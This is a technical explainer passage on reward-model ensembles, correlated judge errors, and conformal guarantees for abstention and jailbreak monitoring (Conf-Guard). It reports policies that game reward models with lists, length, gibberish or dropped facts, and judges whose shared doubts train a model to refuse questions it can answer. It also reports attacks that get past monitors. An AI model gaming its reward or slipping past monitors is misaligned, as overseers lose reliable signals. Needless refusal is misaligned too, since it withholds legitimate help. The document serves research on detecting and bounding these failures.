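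The check would also be weaker if the policy had trained against the same ensemble. Training would have favored drafts that those models score highly, including any they overrate, so a developer would want to keep some reward models out of training and use them for the check. Even with these separate models, disagreement reveals an error only if some of them avoid it. If all ten models had learned that giving a caller the requested address is simply helpful, they would all score the reply at 2, and the pessimistic reward would also be 2.

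## What if all the reward models make the same mistake?

The reward models in an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons, so they are likely to share errors.

### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the shared pretraining matters. At each of three sizes, they pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed (which also determined the sample of web text). They then trained each copy as a reward model five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and summarising news articles without adding anything false. This gave them 25 reward models per task at each size.

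The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when one model picked the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its pick. By the model's own scores, picking raised the average from 0.67 to 2.88. The picks averaged 2.63 when scored by models with the same pretraining and 2.35 when scored by models with different pretraining, so the improvement was about 89% and 76% as large by those scores. Using one of the models as the reward for reinforcement learning widened the disagreement further.

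This is roughly how an uncertainty signal should behave, with the models agreeing on familiar responses and disagreeing on those found by optimisation. The pattern also suggests that models with the same pretraining share some errors that differently pretrained models avoid. Consistent with this, best-of-64 summaries chosen by an ensemble of five differently pretrained models beat ordinary summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

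The judge in that contest was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, they found more overoptimisation. The first judge apparently shared some of the errors it was supposed to detect.

### Lists, length and missing numbers

Even the ensembles of differently pretrained reward models rewarded some plainly bad habits. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, as did the passages they copied from the posts. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that says less is less likely to contain errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also found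 each of these habits in policies trained against the individual reward models in the ensemble.

Disagreement between reward models gives little protection when they all make the same mistake. Suppose the summaries in the comparisons are all about 30 words long, and the slightly longer ones win slightly more often. Three reward models learn to add 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 points for each extra word. For a summary with 50 extra words, their scores are 2, 2.5 and 3. The models disagree more than they do about shorter summaries, but the lowest score is also higher. A policy can therefore raise even the lowest score without limit by writing more, well past the length readers want.

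Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Later work with language models as judges found the same pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgements of several evaluators at first improved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. Shared errors can also make a model too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt about some kind of correct answer, the model they train learns to refuse that kind of question even when it knows the answer. Using a panel of judges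 did not remove the problem.

### How well does disagreement track error?

These habits are extreme cases, so they don't show how useful disagreement is on ordinary responses. Gleave and Irving (2022) had measured this a year earlier in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from that model, so they could calculate each ensemble's actual error on every comparison.

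The rank correlation between the reward models' disagreement and their error was 0.25 for ensembles of three and reached 0.36 with 42 members. Disagreement explained an estimated 13% of the variation in error at most. In a separate test, using disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next worked no better than choosing at random.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models in their ensemble were too similar because they all came from a single pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this. Gleave and Irving tested only small models (at most 1.3 billion parameters) on summarisation, so their exact figures may not carry over to current systems.

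### Shared and private error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what disagreement can measure. Take one request and many possible responses to it. In the simplest version of their analysis, the score that reward model k gives a response is

rₖ = q + c + uₖ,

where q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all the models share, and uₖ is an error private to model k. (A constant added to every response's score would not affect which response wins, so the formula leaves it out.) If the errors are independent of one another and there are K models, then

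variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / K,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (K − 1) / K,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The shared error c appears in the first formula and not in the second.

If ten reward models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors are independent, their expected disagreement is 0.9 and their average score has an error variance of only 0.1. If they all make the same error, their disagreement is zero and the average is as unreliable as a single model's score. The average can therefore be less reliable when the models agree than when they disagree.

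The correlation ρ between two models' errors is the shared part of the variance, Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)). An ensemble of K models is then as accurate as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent models. Statisticians have long used this formula for surveys, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. It gives these effective numbers:

| Models in the ensemble | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
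|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, five models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding 95 more raises that only to about 1.7. Halving the correlation helps far more than adding models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for policies trained against an ensemble of K reward models. If the models have no bias in common, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable value as K grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. If they share a bias, training still converges, but to the policy that is best according to the biased scores.

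### How correlated are real judges?

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had already labelled every pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above about 2.6 independent votes.

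All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and a judge counts as "wrong" when it disagrees with the majority of the people. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. On 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench, a test of choosing between two responses, which is closer to what reward models do.

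Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with the best judge from each developer was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a plain majority vote on another.

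Disagreement still helped predict errors, since the panel's majority was right on 90.9% of the unanimous pairs but on only 63.1% of the others. A system that escalated every split decision would catch most of the panel's errors, but it would have to escalate about two-thirds of all the pairs.

Similar correlations appear in other tasks:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on two leaderboards. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, where random choice would give 33% and 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.
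- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.
- **Mathematics problems.** *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models on 330 problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, about twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

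The effective-number formula uses only the average correlation between pairs. That is enough to calculate the variance of the mean score, but it can understate the chance that every member fails at once, as the mathematics result shows. The estimate is rough because there were only 17 such failures. The finding about accuracy is also discouraging, because developers normally want the most accurate judges available.

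Unlike these judges, the members of a reward-model ensemble usually learn from the same set of preference comparisons, which could plausibly make their errors more alike.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

Selection makes a shared error worse, because the winning draft is often one that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overrating of the draft with the highest average score among n drafts. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, it is at most

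√(2v · log n),

where v is the variance of the average score's error and the logarithm is natural. For reward models with an error variance of 1 each, the bound is:

| Ensemble | v | 10 drafts | 100 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model | 1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 models, ρ = 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 models, ρ = 0.6 | 0.604 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 independent models | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

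The square root of a logarithm grows slowly, so going from 10 drafts to 1,000 multiplies the bound by only 1.7. Still, a hundred correlated models choosing among 10 drafts have the same bound as five independent models choosing among 1,000. The loss in true quality, compared with the best draft available, is at most twice the bound. The actual overrating can be well below the bound. The bound assumes that the distribution of errors stays the same throughout the search, which may not hold when a policy changes as it trains against the ensemble.

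The experiments with real reward models were consistent with this. Four models from three families were worth about 1.5 independent ones. When the four chose among 32 drafts, they overrated the winner by 0.80, compared with 1.19 for a single model. With drafts from a different language model, the figures were 0.69 and 1.27. The loss in true quality shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 with the first set of drafts and from 1.72 to 1.45 with the second. These tests used a separate reward model's score as "true quality", so some of the apparent shared error may have been that model's own.

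GSM8K problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the answers. Afrin and Shihab had a very weak model write 32 solutions to each of 120 problems. At least one solution was correct for about 37% of the problems, but the solution with the highest average score from five reward models was correct for only 10%. Averaging was 2.8 percentage points better than using the reward models individually. No other tested rule for combining scores, including taking the minimum and penalizing uncertainty, was clearly better than averaging at finding correct solutions.

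### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no statistic calculated from the reward models' scores, including their spread, can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose ten reward models all give a score of 2 to the reply in which the landlord's assistant includes the former tenant's address. The reply's true quality might be 2, in which case the models are right, or −1, in which case they all overrate it by 3. The ten scores are the same in both cases, so anything calculated from them is also the same, including a mean, a minimum, a variance or the output of a neural network.

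The general proof takes one line. Choose any function h of the request and the response whose average over the possible responses is zero. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error:

(q + h) + (c − h) + uₖ = q + c + uₖ.

If a change in the responses' quality is offset by a change in the error that all the reward models share, every score stays the same. Adding more models or responses doesn't help separate the two, because the same offset is possible for all of them.

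Separating the two cases requires an anchor, which is a measurement of quality from outside the ensemble, such as a person's judgement or a program that checks answers. Subtracting the anchor from each model's score gives an estimate of that model's error. But every estimate uses the same anchor, so any error in the anchor looks exactly like an error the models share. If the anchor's error has a variance of 0.5 and the true shared error has a variance of 0.6, the measured shared variance will be 1.1.

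Two anchors can solve this problem if their errors are independent. The researcher estimates the ensemble's error once with each anchor and calculates the covariance of the two estimates. The anchors' errors cancel out on average, which leaves the variance of the ensemble's error. In simulations, this method came within 0.002 of the true value.

Independent anchors are hard to find outside mathematics. Two reward models from different families, both outside the ensemble, had a rank correlation of 0.42 between their scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so they tended to disagree about which responses were better. Deciding whether a landlord's assistant should share an address is much more like answering an open-ended prompt than solving a math problem.

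Anchors can also require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used theirs to calculate a guaranteed limit on how much the chosen draft could be overrated. With 80 pairs of GSM8K solutions, the limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores, and they estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Training on responses that a second model doubts

Disagreement can at least expose private errors, and developers can then train them away. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Its reward was

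r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y),

provided that r₁, the score from the model under test, was above that model's average for ordinary responses. The researchers kept the responses on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly.

The method found weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Another favored long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third, with 340 billion parameters, favored responses without punctuation. Human raters agreed in 79–100% of cases that the response was worse than an ordinary one that the reward model had scored lower.

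Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training comparisons, each as the rejected alternative to an ordinary response, and trained the reward model again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before their quality declined. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

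They also tested when disagreement predicts response quality. Among ordinary responses, its correlation with a stronger reward model's score was −0.05, so it was almost useless as a predictor. Among responses from the adversarial policy, where disagreement was much higher, the correlation was −0.70. This favours treating high disagreement as an alarm over subtracting disagreement from every reward.

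The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate. In their formula, if both models give a bad response a 2 and λ is more than 1, the policy's reward is negative, so the policy learns to avoid the responses that would reveal a shared error. Most of the weaknesses the method did find were not shared, since the others seldom overrated responses that one of the three leading models overrated.

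### Does staying close to familiar behaviour help?

Another defence is to keep the policy near behaviour that the reward models' training data covers well. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can backfire. They trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of comparisons, with a weak, medium or strong penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K.

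The measure of damage adds up the periods in which the ensemble's reward had grown more than accuracy had, relative to their starting values. It rose from 31.1 with the weak penalty to 43.0 with the medium one and 145.8 with the strong one. Average disagreement within the ensemble also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the more cautious models wrote responses slightly closer to the reward models' training data.

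The evidence for a paradox is weak. It comes from three settings in one family of models, and for most of the training the gap between reward and accuracy was negative, which by the paper's definition means that accuracy had grown more than the reward. In one setting the gap reached −3 million, apparently because the calculation divides by a starting accuracy close to zero. The proposed explanation is that a stronger penalty makes the model's responses less varied, but the three versions had nearly the same entropy, and the proof in the appendix shows entropy increasing with the penalty. The safest reading is that caution in an early stage of training does not guarantee safety in a later one.

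### Inputs missing from every member's data

Every reward model could generalise in the same wrong way to an input unlike anything in the training comparisons. For example, the reward models for the landlord's assistant may have learned from thousands of comparisons in which a reply with the requested information (the day of the bin collection, the code for the bicycle shed) beat a reply without it. If none of those comparisons involved another person's privacy, every model could give a high score to a reply that shares the address.

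Using reward models with different pretraining makes a shared mistake less likely, since one model may have learned something about privacy that affects its scores. But different pretraining doesn't supply the missing judgement, and models pretrained on similar web text may well have the same gaps.

Measuring how far a reply is from the comparisons, as a Bayesian last layer does, could work better here, and Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on such methods. The proof about shared errors doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the scores. The method would still need an embedding that separates private information from the code for the bicycle shed, and it would flag many good replies that are unfamiliar.

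Suppose that 100 of 1,000 draft replies to a new kind of request are unacceptable. The reward models in an ensemble disagree on 60 of these and on 90 of the good replies, and they all give high scores to the rest. If the system escalates every disagreement, it escalates 150 replies and releases 850, of which 40 are unacceptable. That lowers the unacceptable share from 10% to 4.7%. But those 40 replies have the same high scores and low disagreement as the 810 good ones, so the developer can learn the 4.7% figure only by having someone outside the ensemble check a sample of the released replies.

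## What do selective and conformal prediction guarantee?

Checking a sample of a system's replies shows the developer the error rate, and can also show how cautious the system must be to keep its errors below a chosen limit. Selective and conformal prediction turn such checks into guarantees. These guarantees hold for any uncertainty signal, even a useless one, but the quality of the signal affects how often the system has to abstain.

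### The reject option

In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing. His rule is to reject an input when the probability of an error exceeds a threshold t. No other rule makes fewer errors at the same answer rate. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d, the best threshold is t = d. (This is the middle-value reward for abstaining again, with c = 1 − d.)

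Suppose the landlord's assistant drafts 1,000 replies, and somebody knows the chance that each is unacceptable. The last two columns show what happens if the system sends the replies in that row and in all the rows above it:

| Chance of being unacceptable | Replies | Unacceptable replies | Answer rate | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 80% | 2.0% |
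| 20% | 100 | 20 | 90% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 100% | 8.6% |

If passing a request to the landlord is a tenth as bad as sending an unacceptable reply, the system should send the first two groups of replies and pass the remaining requests to the landlord. Selective prediction always involves a trade-off between the error rate and the number of replies sent. Here, the system could halve its error rate again, from 2% to 1%, but only by withholding another 200 replies, of which 190 are fine.

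Chow's rule requires the true probability of an error, which nobody has for a language model. A real system has an uncertainty signal u that at best ranks inputs roughly by their probability of error, so the developer has to estimate from data how often the system errs on the inputs it accepts at each threshold.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

Suppose the system answers whenever u is at most t. The quantity to limit is the error among answered inputs,

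R(t) = P(error | u ≤ t).

A calibration set gives an estimate of R(t) for every threshold t. But a developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best will tend to pick one that did well on those examples by chance.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The developer chooses a limit α on the error and a probability δ with which the procedure may fail, and lists some candidate thresholds. For each candidate, the hypothesis is that R(t) exceeds α. Its p-value is, roughly, the chance of seeing so few errors on the calibration set if the true error rate were α. The developer rejects the hypotheses with small p-values, using a cutoff strict enough that the chance of approving even one bad threshold is at most δ. Any approved threshold t̂ may then go into use, and

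P(R(t̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 5% and the allowed failure probability is 10%. If the system answers n calibration inputs at some threshold and makes no errors, the p-value is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 10% at n = 45. With one error, the system must answer 77 inputs to reach the same level, and with two errors, 105. So to certify a limit of 5% with 77 answered inputs, the observed error rate can be at most 1 in 77, or 1.3%.

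Those numbers are for a single threshold. With 20 candidates, the simplest correction divides δ by 20, and a threshold then needs 104 answers without an error. Fixed sequence testing avoids this division by testing the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, usually from most to least cautious, and stopping at the first failure. The first threshold must let the system answer at least 45 calibration inputs, or testing ends with no threshold approved.

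This testing is necessary because a more cautious threshold does not always lower the error rate among the answers given. If a system's most confident answer is wrong, a threshold that allows only that answer produces an error rate of 100%.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. In its original form the system outputs a set of possible labels, and the guarantee is that the set contains the right one with a probability of at least γ, the guarantee level. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a model sorts tenants' requests into "answer", "refuse" and "ask the landlord", and gives each label a probability. The steps are:

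1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the label y seems wrong for the request x, such as 1 minus the model's probability for y.
2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of the n requests in the calibration set.
3. Let q be the k-th smallest of these scores, where k = ⌈(n + 1)γ⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new request, output every label that scores q or less: C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }.

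With 99 calibration requests and a guarantee level of 90%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives the three labels 90%, 8% and 2% for a request, the set contains only "answer", so the system can answer. If it gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, the set contains both "answer" and "refuse", so the system should abstain.

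The guarantee assumes that the calibration requests and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption. Under this assumption, the score of the new request's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

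However, this guarantee is an average over all requests. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) points out that it does not carry over to a selected subset. Suppose the overall miss rate is 10%, the system acts only on the half of requests that get a single-label set, and all the misses fall in that half. The miss rate among the requests it acts on is then 20%. To limit errors among those requests, a method has to control their error rate directly, as Learn then Test does.

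Misses can also differ in how much they matter. Conformal risk control limits the average of a loss, which could be 1 for revealing a tenant's bank details and 0.2 for revealing a first name. For losses between 0 and 1, the developer chooses the least cautious setting at which the average loss on the calibration set is no more than

α − (1 − α) / n.

With a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration examples, this comes to 9.91%. The method works only for losses that never increase as the system becomes more cautious, so it can't be used for the error rate among answered inputs. *C-SafeGen* (2026) applies conformal bounds of this kind to text generation, using an existing safety classifier to check each claim as the model produces it.

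### The price of a bad score

A developer can apply the idea to attacks by filling the calibration set with attacks and choosing a threshold that stops the required share of them. The ranking argument then guarantees that the system will stop at least that share of future attacks from the same source.

It would do so even if the score were a random number. But a random number is no higher for attacks than for harmless requests, so a rule that stops 95% of attacks would also stop 95% of everything else. Better scores reduce this cost. If the scores of attacks and of harmless requests both follow bell curves of the same width, the false-alarm rate depends on how far apart the two curves are:

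| Distance between the averages, in standard deviations | False alarms when stopping 95% of attacks | False alarms when stopping 99% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random score) | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |

The guarantee is equally valid in every row, but few people would use the systems in the first two.

A developer can also calibrate on harmless inputs, so that the guarantee limits false alarms instead. Angelopoulos and Bates did this with a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, setting the limit at 10%. The system then flagged 70% of the toxic comments. The theorem guarantees only the limit on false alarms, so the share of toxic comments flagged could be lower on a different set.

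### How many attacks does calibration need?

With n attacks in the calibration set, the threshold must stop at least (n + 1)γ of them. For 99 attacks and a guarantee level of 95% that is 95 attacks, so four may get through. For 19 attacks it is all 19. For 18 it is 18.05, which is more than there are, and the only rule that satisfies the requirement is to halt everything. The smallest useful calibration set has γ / (1 − γ) attacks:

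| Guarantee level | Smallest calibration set | Attacks that may get through when there are 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 99 |
| 95% | 19 | 49 |
| 99% | 99 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | The rule must halt everything |

With a calibration set of the minimum size, the most innocent-looking attack in the set determines the threshold. If that attack looks almost the same as an ordinary request, the system must also stop many ordinary requests.

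With a small calibration set, the true share of attacks stopped can also fall noticeably short of the guarantee level, because that level is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 attacks and a level of 95%, the true share is between about 91% and 98% for nine in ten calibration sets, and it is below 95% for about 44% of all sets. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 examples for most purposes. Learn then Test handles this risk explicitly, since δ is the probability of drawing a calibration set that leads to a bad threshold.

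The guarantee also averages over attacks. If 5% of all attacks are in Zulu, a system could miss every one of them and still stop 95% of the total. Calibrating separately for each language would fix this, but it would require at least 19 attacks in each language.

### Conf-Guard

Some jailbreaks are spread over several turns of a conversation, and each turn may look harmless by itself. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) extends the conformal guarantee to such conversations.

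After each turn t, their system computes a score sₜ from the conversation so far, which is low when a jailbreak seems to have occurred. The first time the score is at or below a threshold λ, the system ends the conversation and withholds the latest response. The number of responses that the user sees is therefore

τ(λ) = (first t with sₜ ≤ λ) − 1,

or all of them if the score never gets that low. Suppose the score is −log of a classifier's probability that the latest response is a jailbreak, and that the classifier gives three successive responses probabilities of 2%, 10% and 60%. The scores are 3.9, 2.3 and 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the user sees two responses and the conversation ends before the third.

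For calibration, the developer collects n attack conversations and marks the last response in each, τ\*, that the user may safely see. The threshold λ̂ is the lowest one that ends at least (n + 1)γ of these conversations in time. The theorem covers a new attack conversation that is exchangeable with the calibration ones, provided the developer chose the score independently of them all:

P(τ(λ̂) ≤ τ\*) ≥ γ.

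Only whole conversations have to be exchangeable, so an attacker can change tactics between turns in response to what the model does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could build the calibration set by hiring randomly chosen teams to attack the model. The guarantee would then apply to further attacks by teams from the same pool. It sometimes failed in a test with attack strategies missing from the calibration set.

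Any score will do for the theorem, so the researchers looked for scores that cause few false alarms. One comes from an existing jailbreak classifier, as in the example. The other is an outlier score, minus the average distance between the latest turn's embedding and its five nearest neighbours among harmless turns. They combined the two in several ways:

- The system can add the scores and calibrate the sum. Feng and colleagues also added a classifier's score to an outlier score, and calibrating on attacks is what gives such a sum a guarantee.
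- It can calibrate each score separately and end the conversation when either one reaches its threshold. This needs no correction, because the second score can only make the system stop earlier.
- It can wait until both scores have reached their thresholds. Each then needs a stricter level of its own, 97.5% for an overall 95%, which raises the smallest calibration set from 19 attacks to 39. (A refinement based on ranks can be less strict.)

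No existing dataset had everything the tests required, so Zhang and colleagues built six. In four of them, one language model attacks another, using 13 jailbreak strategies on ten topics. The other two combine attack prompts written by people with harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. In each pair of datasets, one target model behaves normally and the other is told to comply with the attacker's final request, so that stopping the attack depends mostly on the monitor.

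The table shows the results when the system checks each response before the user sees it, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%. The second column gives the lowest attack success rate that any of the tested classifiers achieved alone, and the last gives the guarantee level to which the threshold corresponds (all in per cent):

| Attacker and target | Attack success, best classifier alone | Attack success, Conf-Guard | Guarantee level |
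|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models, compliant target | 3.8 | 3.4 | 97.0 |
| GPT models, normal target | 5.8 | 3.8 | 95.0 |
| Gemini models, normal target | 9.6 | 10.1 | 73.5 |
| Gemini models, compliant target | 13.0 | 12.5 | 85.5 |
| People, normal target | 31.4 | 19.8 | 57.5 |
| People, compliant target | 56.2 | 47.2 | 44.5 |

Attack success ranged from 3.4% to 47.2%. In the first row, the improvement over the classifier is one attack out of 208. The improvement is larger for attacks written by people, where 17 of 86 succeeded against the normal target, compared with 27 for the classifier. When the system judged only the user's prompt, before the model had written a response, attack success ranged from 1.9% to 61.6%.

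The last column matters most in practice, because the theorem limits missed attacks but not false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 5% allowed a guarantee level of 97% against the compliant GPT model, but only 44.5% against human-written attacks on a compliant target. A developer could still demand 95% against those attacks, and the theorem would hold, but the system would stop far more harmless conversations. With the same classifier and a false-alarm rate of 15%, 19.1% of those attacks still succeeded.

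Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are attacks, and the system stops 97% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless conversations. It then stops 97 attacks and 495 harmless conversations, so about five out of six stops are mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues found no violations of the guarantee in any of the 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, apart from small dips that chance can explain. The guarantee also held with only 15 attacks for calibration, although with so few, a level above 93.75% can only be met by halting everything. The levels in the table happened to produce 5% false alarms, which makes the comparison between scores fair, but a developer who wants the guarantee has to fix the level in advance.

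The guarantee also depends on what the labels count as a jailbreak. In one of the paper's examples, a user discussing sports rivalries asks about "unorthodox" ways in which teams or fans have unsettled their opponents. The model mentions fireworks outside a hotel and a changing room without hot water. The labels mark this exchange as a jailbreak, and Conf-Guard stops the conversation there, three turns before GPT-4.1 does. The user did go on to ask how to frame an athlete with a deepfake, so the early stop looks wise in hindsight. A sports fan with the same question might disagree. (Three human annotators agreed with 95.5% of the machine-made labels on average.)

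### Guarantees about "alignment"

Conf-Guard's guarantee applies to attacks, but a person who receives an answer wants to know how likely it is to be bad. Dong and Shinnou (July 2026) address this in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, with a method that closely follows Learn then Test. For each threshold, they count the answers the system would give on the calibration set and the errors among them, then compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. The system uses the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than α. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

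They tried two upper bounds on the true error rate. Hoeffding's bound adds √(log(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of answers and δ is the allowed probability that the true rate exceeds the bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound is calculated from the exact binomial distribution. With 30 errors in 1,000 answers and δ = 10%, Hoeffding's bound is 6.4% and Clopper–Pearson's is about 3.8%, so only the Clopper–Pearson bound is low enough to certify a limit of 5%.

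The experiments covered seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their uncertainty signal was semantic entropy from ten sampled responses, and Dong and Shinnou repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data. These are some of the results with the exact bound on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters:

| Model | Error when answering everything | Answer rate at a 5% limit | Splits with no usable threshold at 5% | Answer rate at a 10% limit |
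|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 0 | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 57.2% | 0 | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 0 | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 86 | 13.2% |

The strongest model could answer two-thirds of the questions with an error rate of at most 5%. Vicuna-13B could answer hardly any. For Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of the questions wrong, the method found no threshold that met this limit in any split.

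"Alignment" in this paper means agreement with a reference answer. An answer is aligned on CommonsenseQA if it is the correct option, and on TriviaQA, where answers are free-form, if it is similar enough to the reference. The method therefore limits factual errors. If the landlord's assistant gives a caller the former tenant's correct address, the reply is aligned in this sense.

The experiments also depart from the theorem by using δ itself instead of dividing it by K, the number of candidate thresholds. Dong and Shinnou justify this by citing fixed sequence testing, but that procedure has to stop at the first failure, while their algorithm checks every threshold and keeps the loosest that passes. In most cases the average error stayed below the limit anyway. One exception is Vicuna-13B with a 5% limit, where the average error was 5.5% across the 14 splits in which the method found a threshold.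 When a method rarely finds a threshold, the ones it does find are likely to come from calibration sets where the error was low by chance.

Gui and colleagues had offered a related guarantee two years earlier, for a whole batch of outputs. Their method trains a small model on part of the labelled data to predict whether an output is good, and keeps the other n examples for calibration. Each new output gets a p-value,

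p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs with an equal or higher prediction) / (n + 1).

An output's p-value is small when few bad outputs have looked as good as it does. The method sorts the p-values of the m outputs in the batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and releases the k outputs with the smallest p-values. With 999 calibration examples, a batch of 100 and α = 10%, it might release 40 outputs, each with a p-value of at most 4%. By the theorem, the share of bad outputs among those released is at most α on average.

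Dong and Shinnou choose one threshold for all future questions, and with probability 1 − δ the true error rate at that threshold is within the limit. Gui and colleagues calculate a new cutoff for every batch, and their limit applies to the share of released outputs that are bad, averaged over batches and calibration sets. A batch in which the system releases nothing counts as having no bad outputs, so a system could in principle release nothing in nine batches out of ten, release only bad outputs in the tenth, and still meet a limit of 10%.

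Gui and colleagues define alignment more broadly, as "a desired property of an output that may vary with the context". Safety could be such a property, but they applied their method to question answering and X-ray reports, comparing the answers with reference answers and the reports with those written by human experts.

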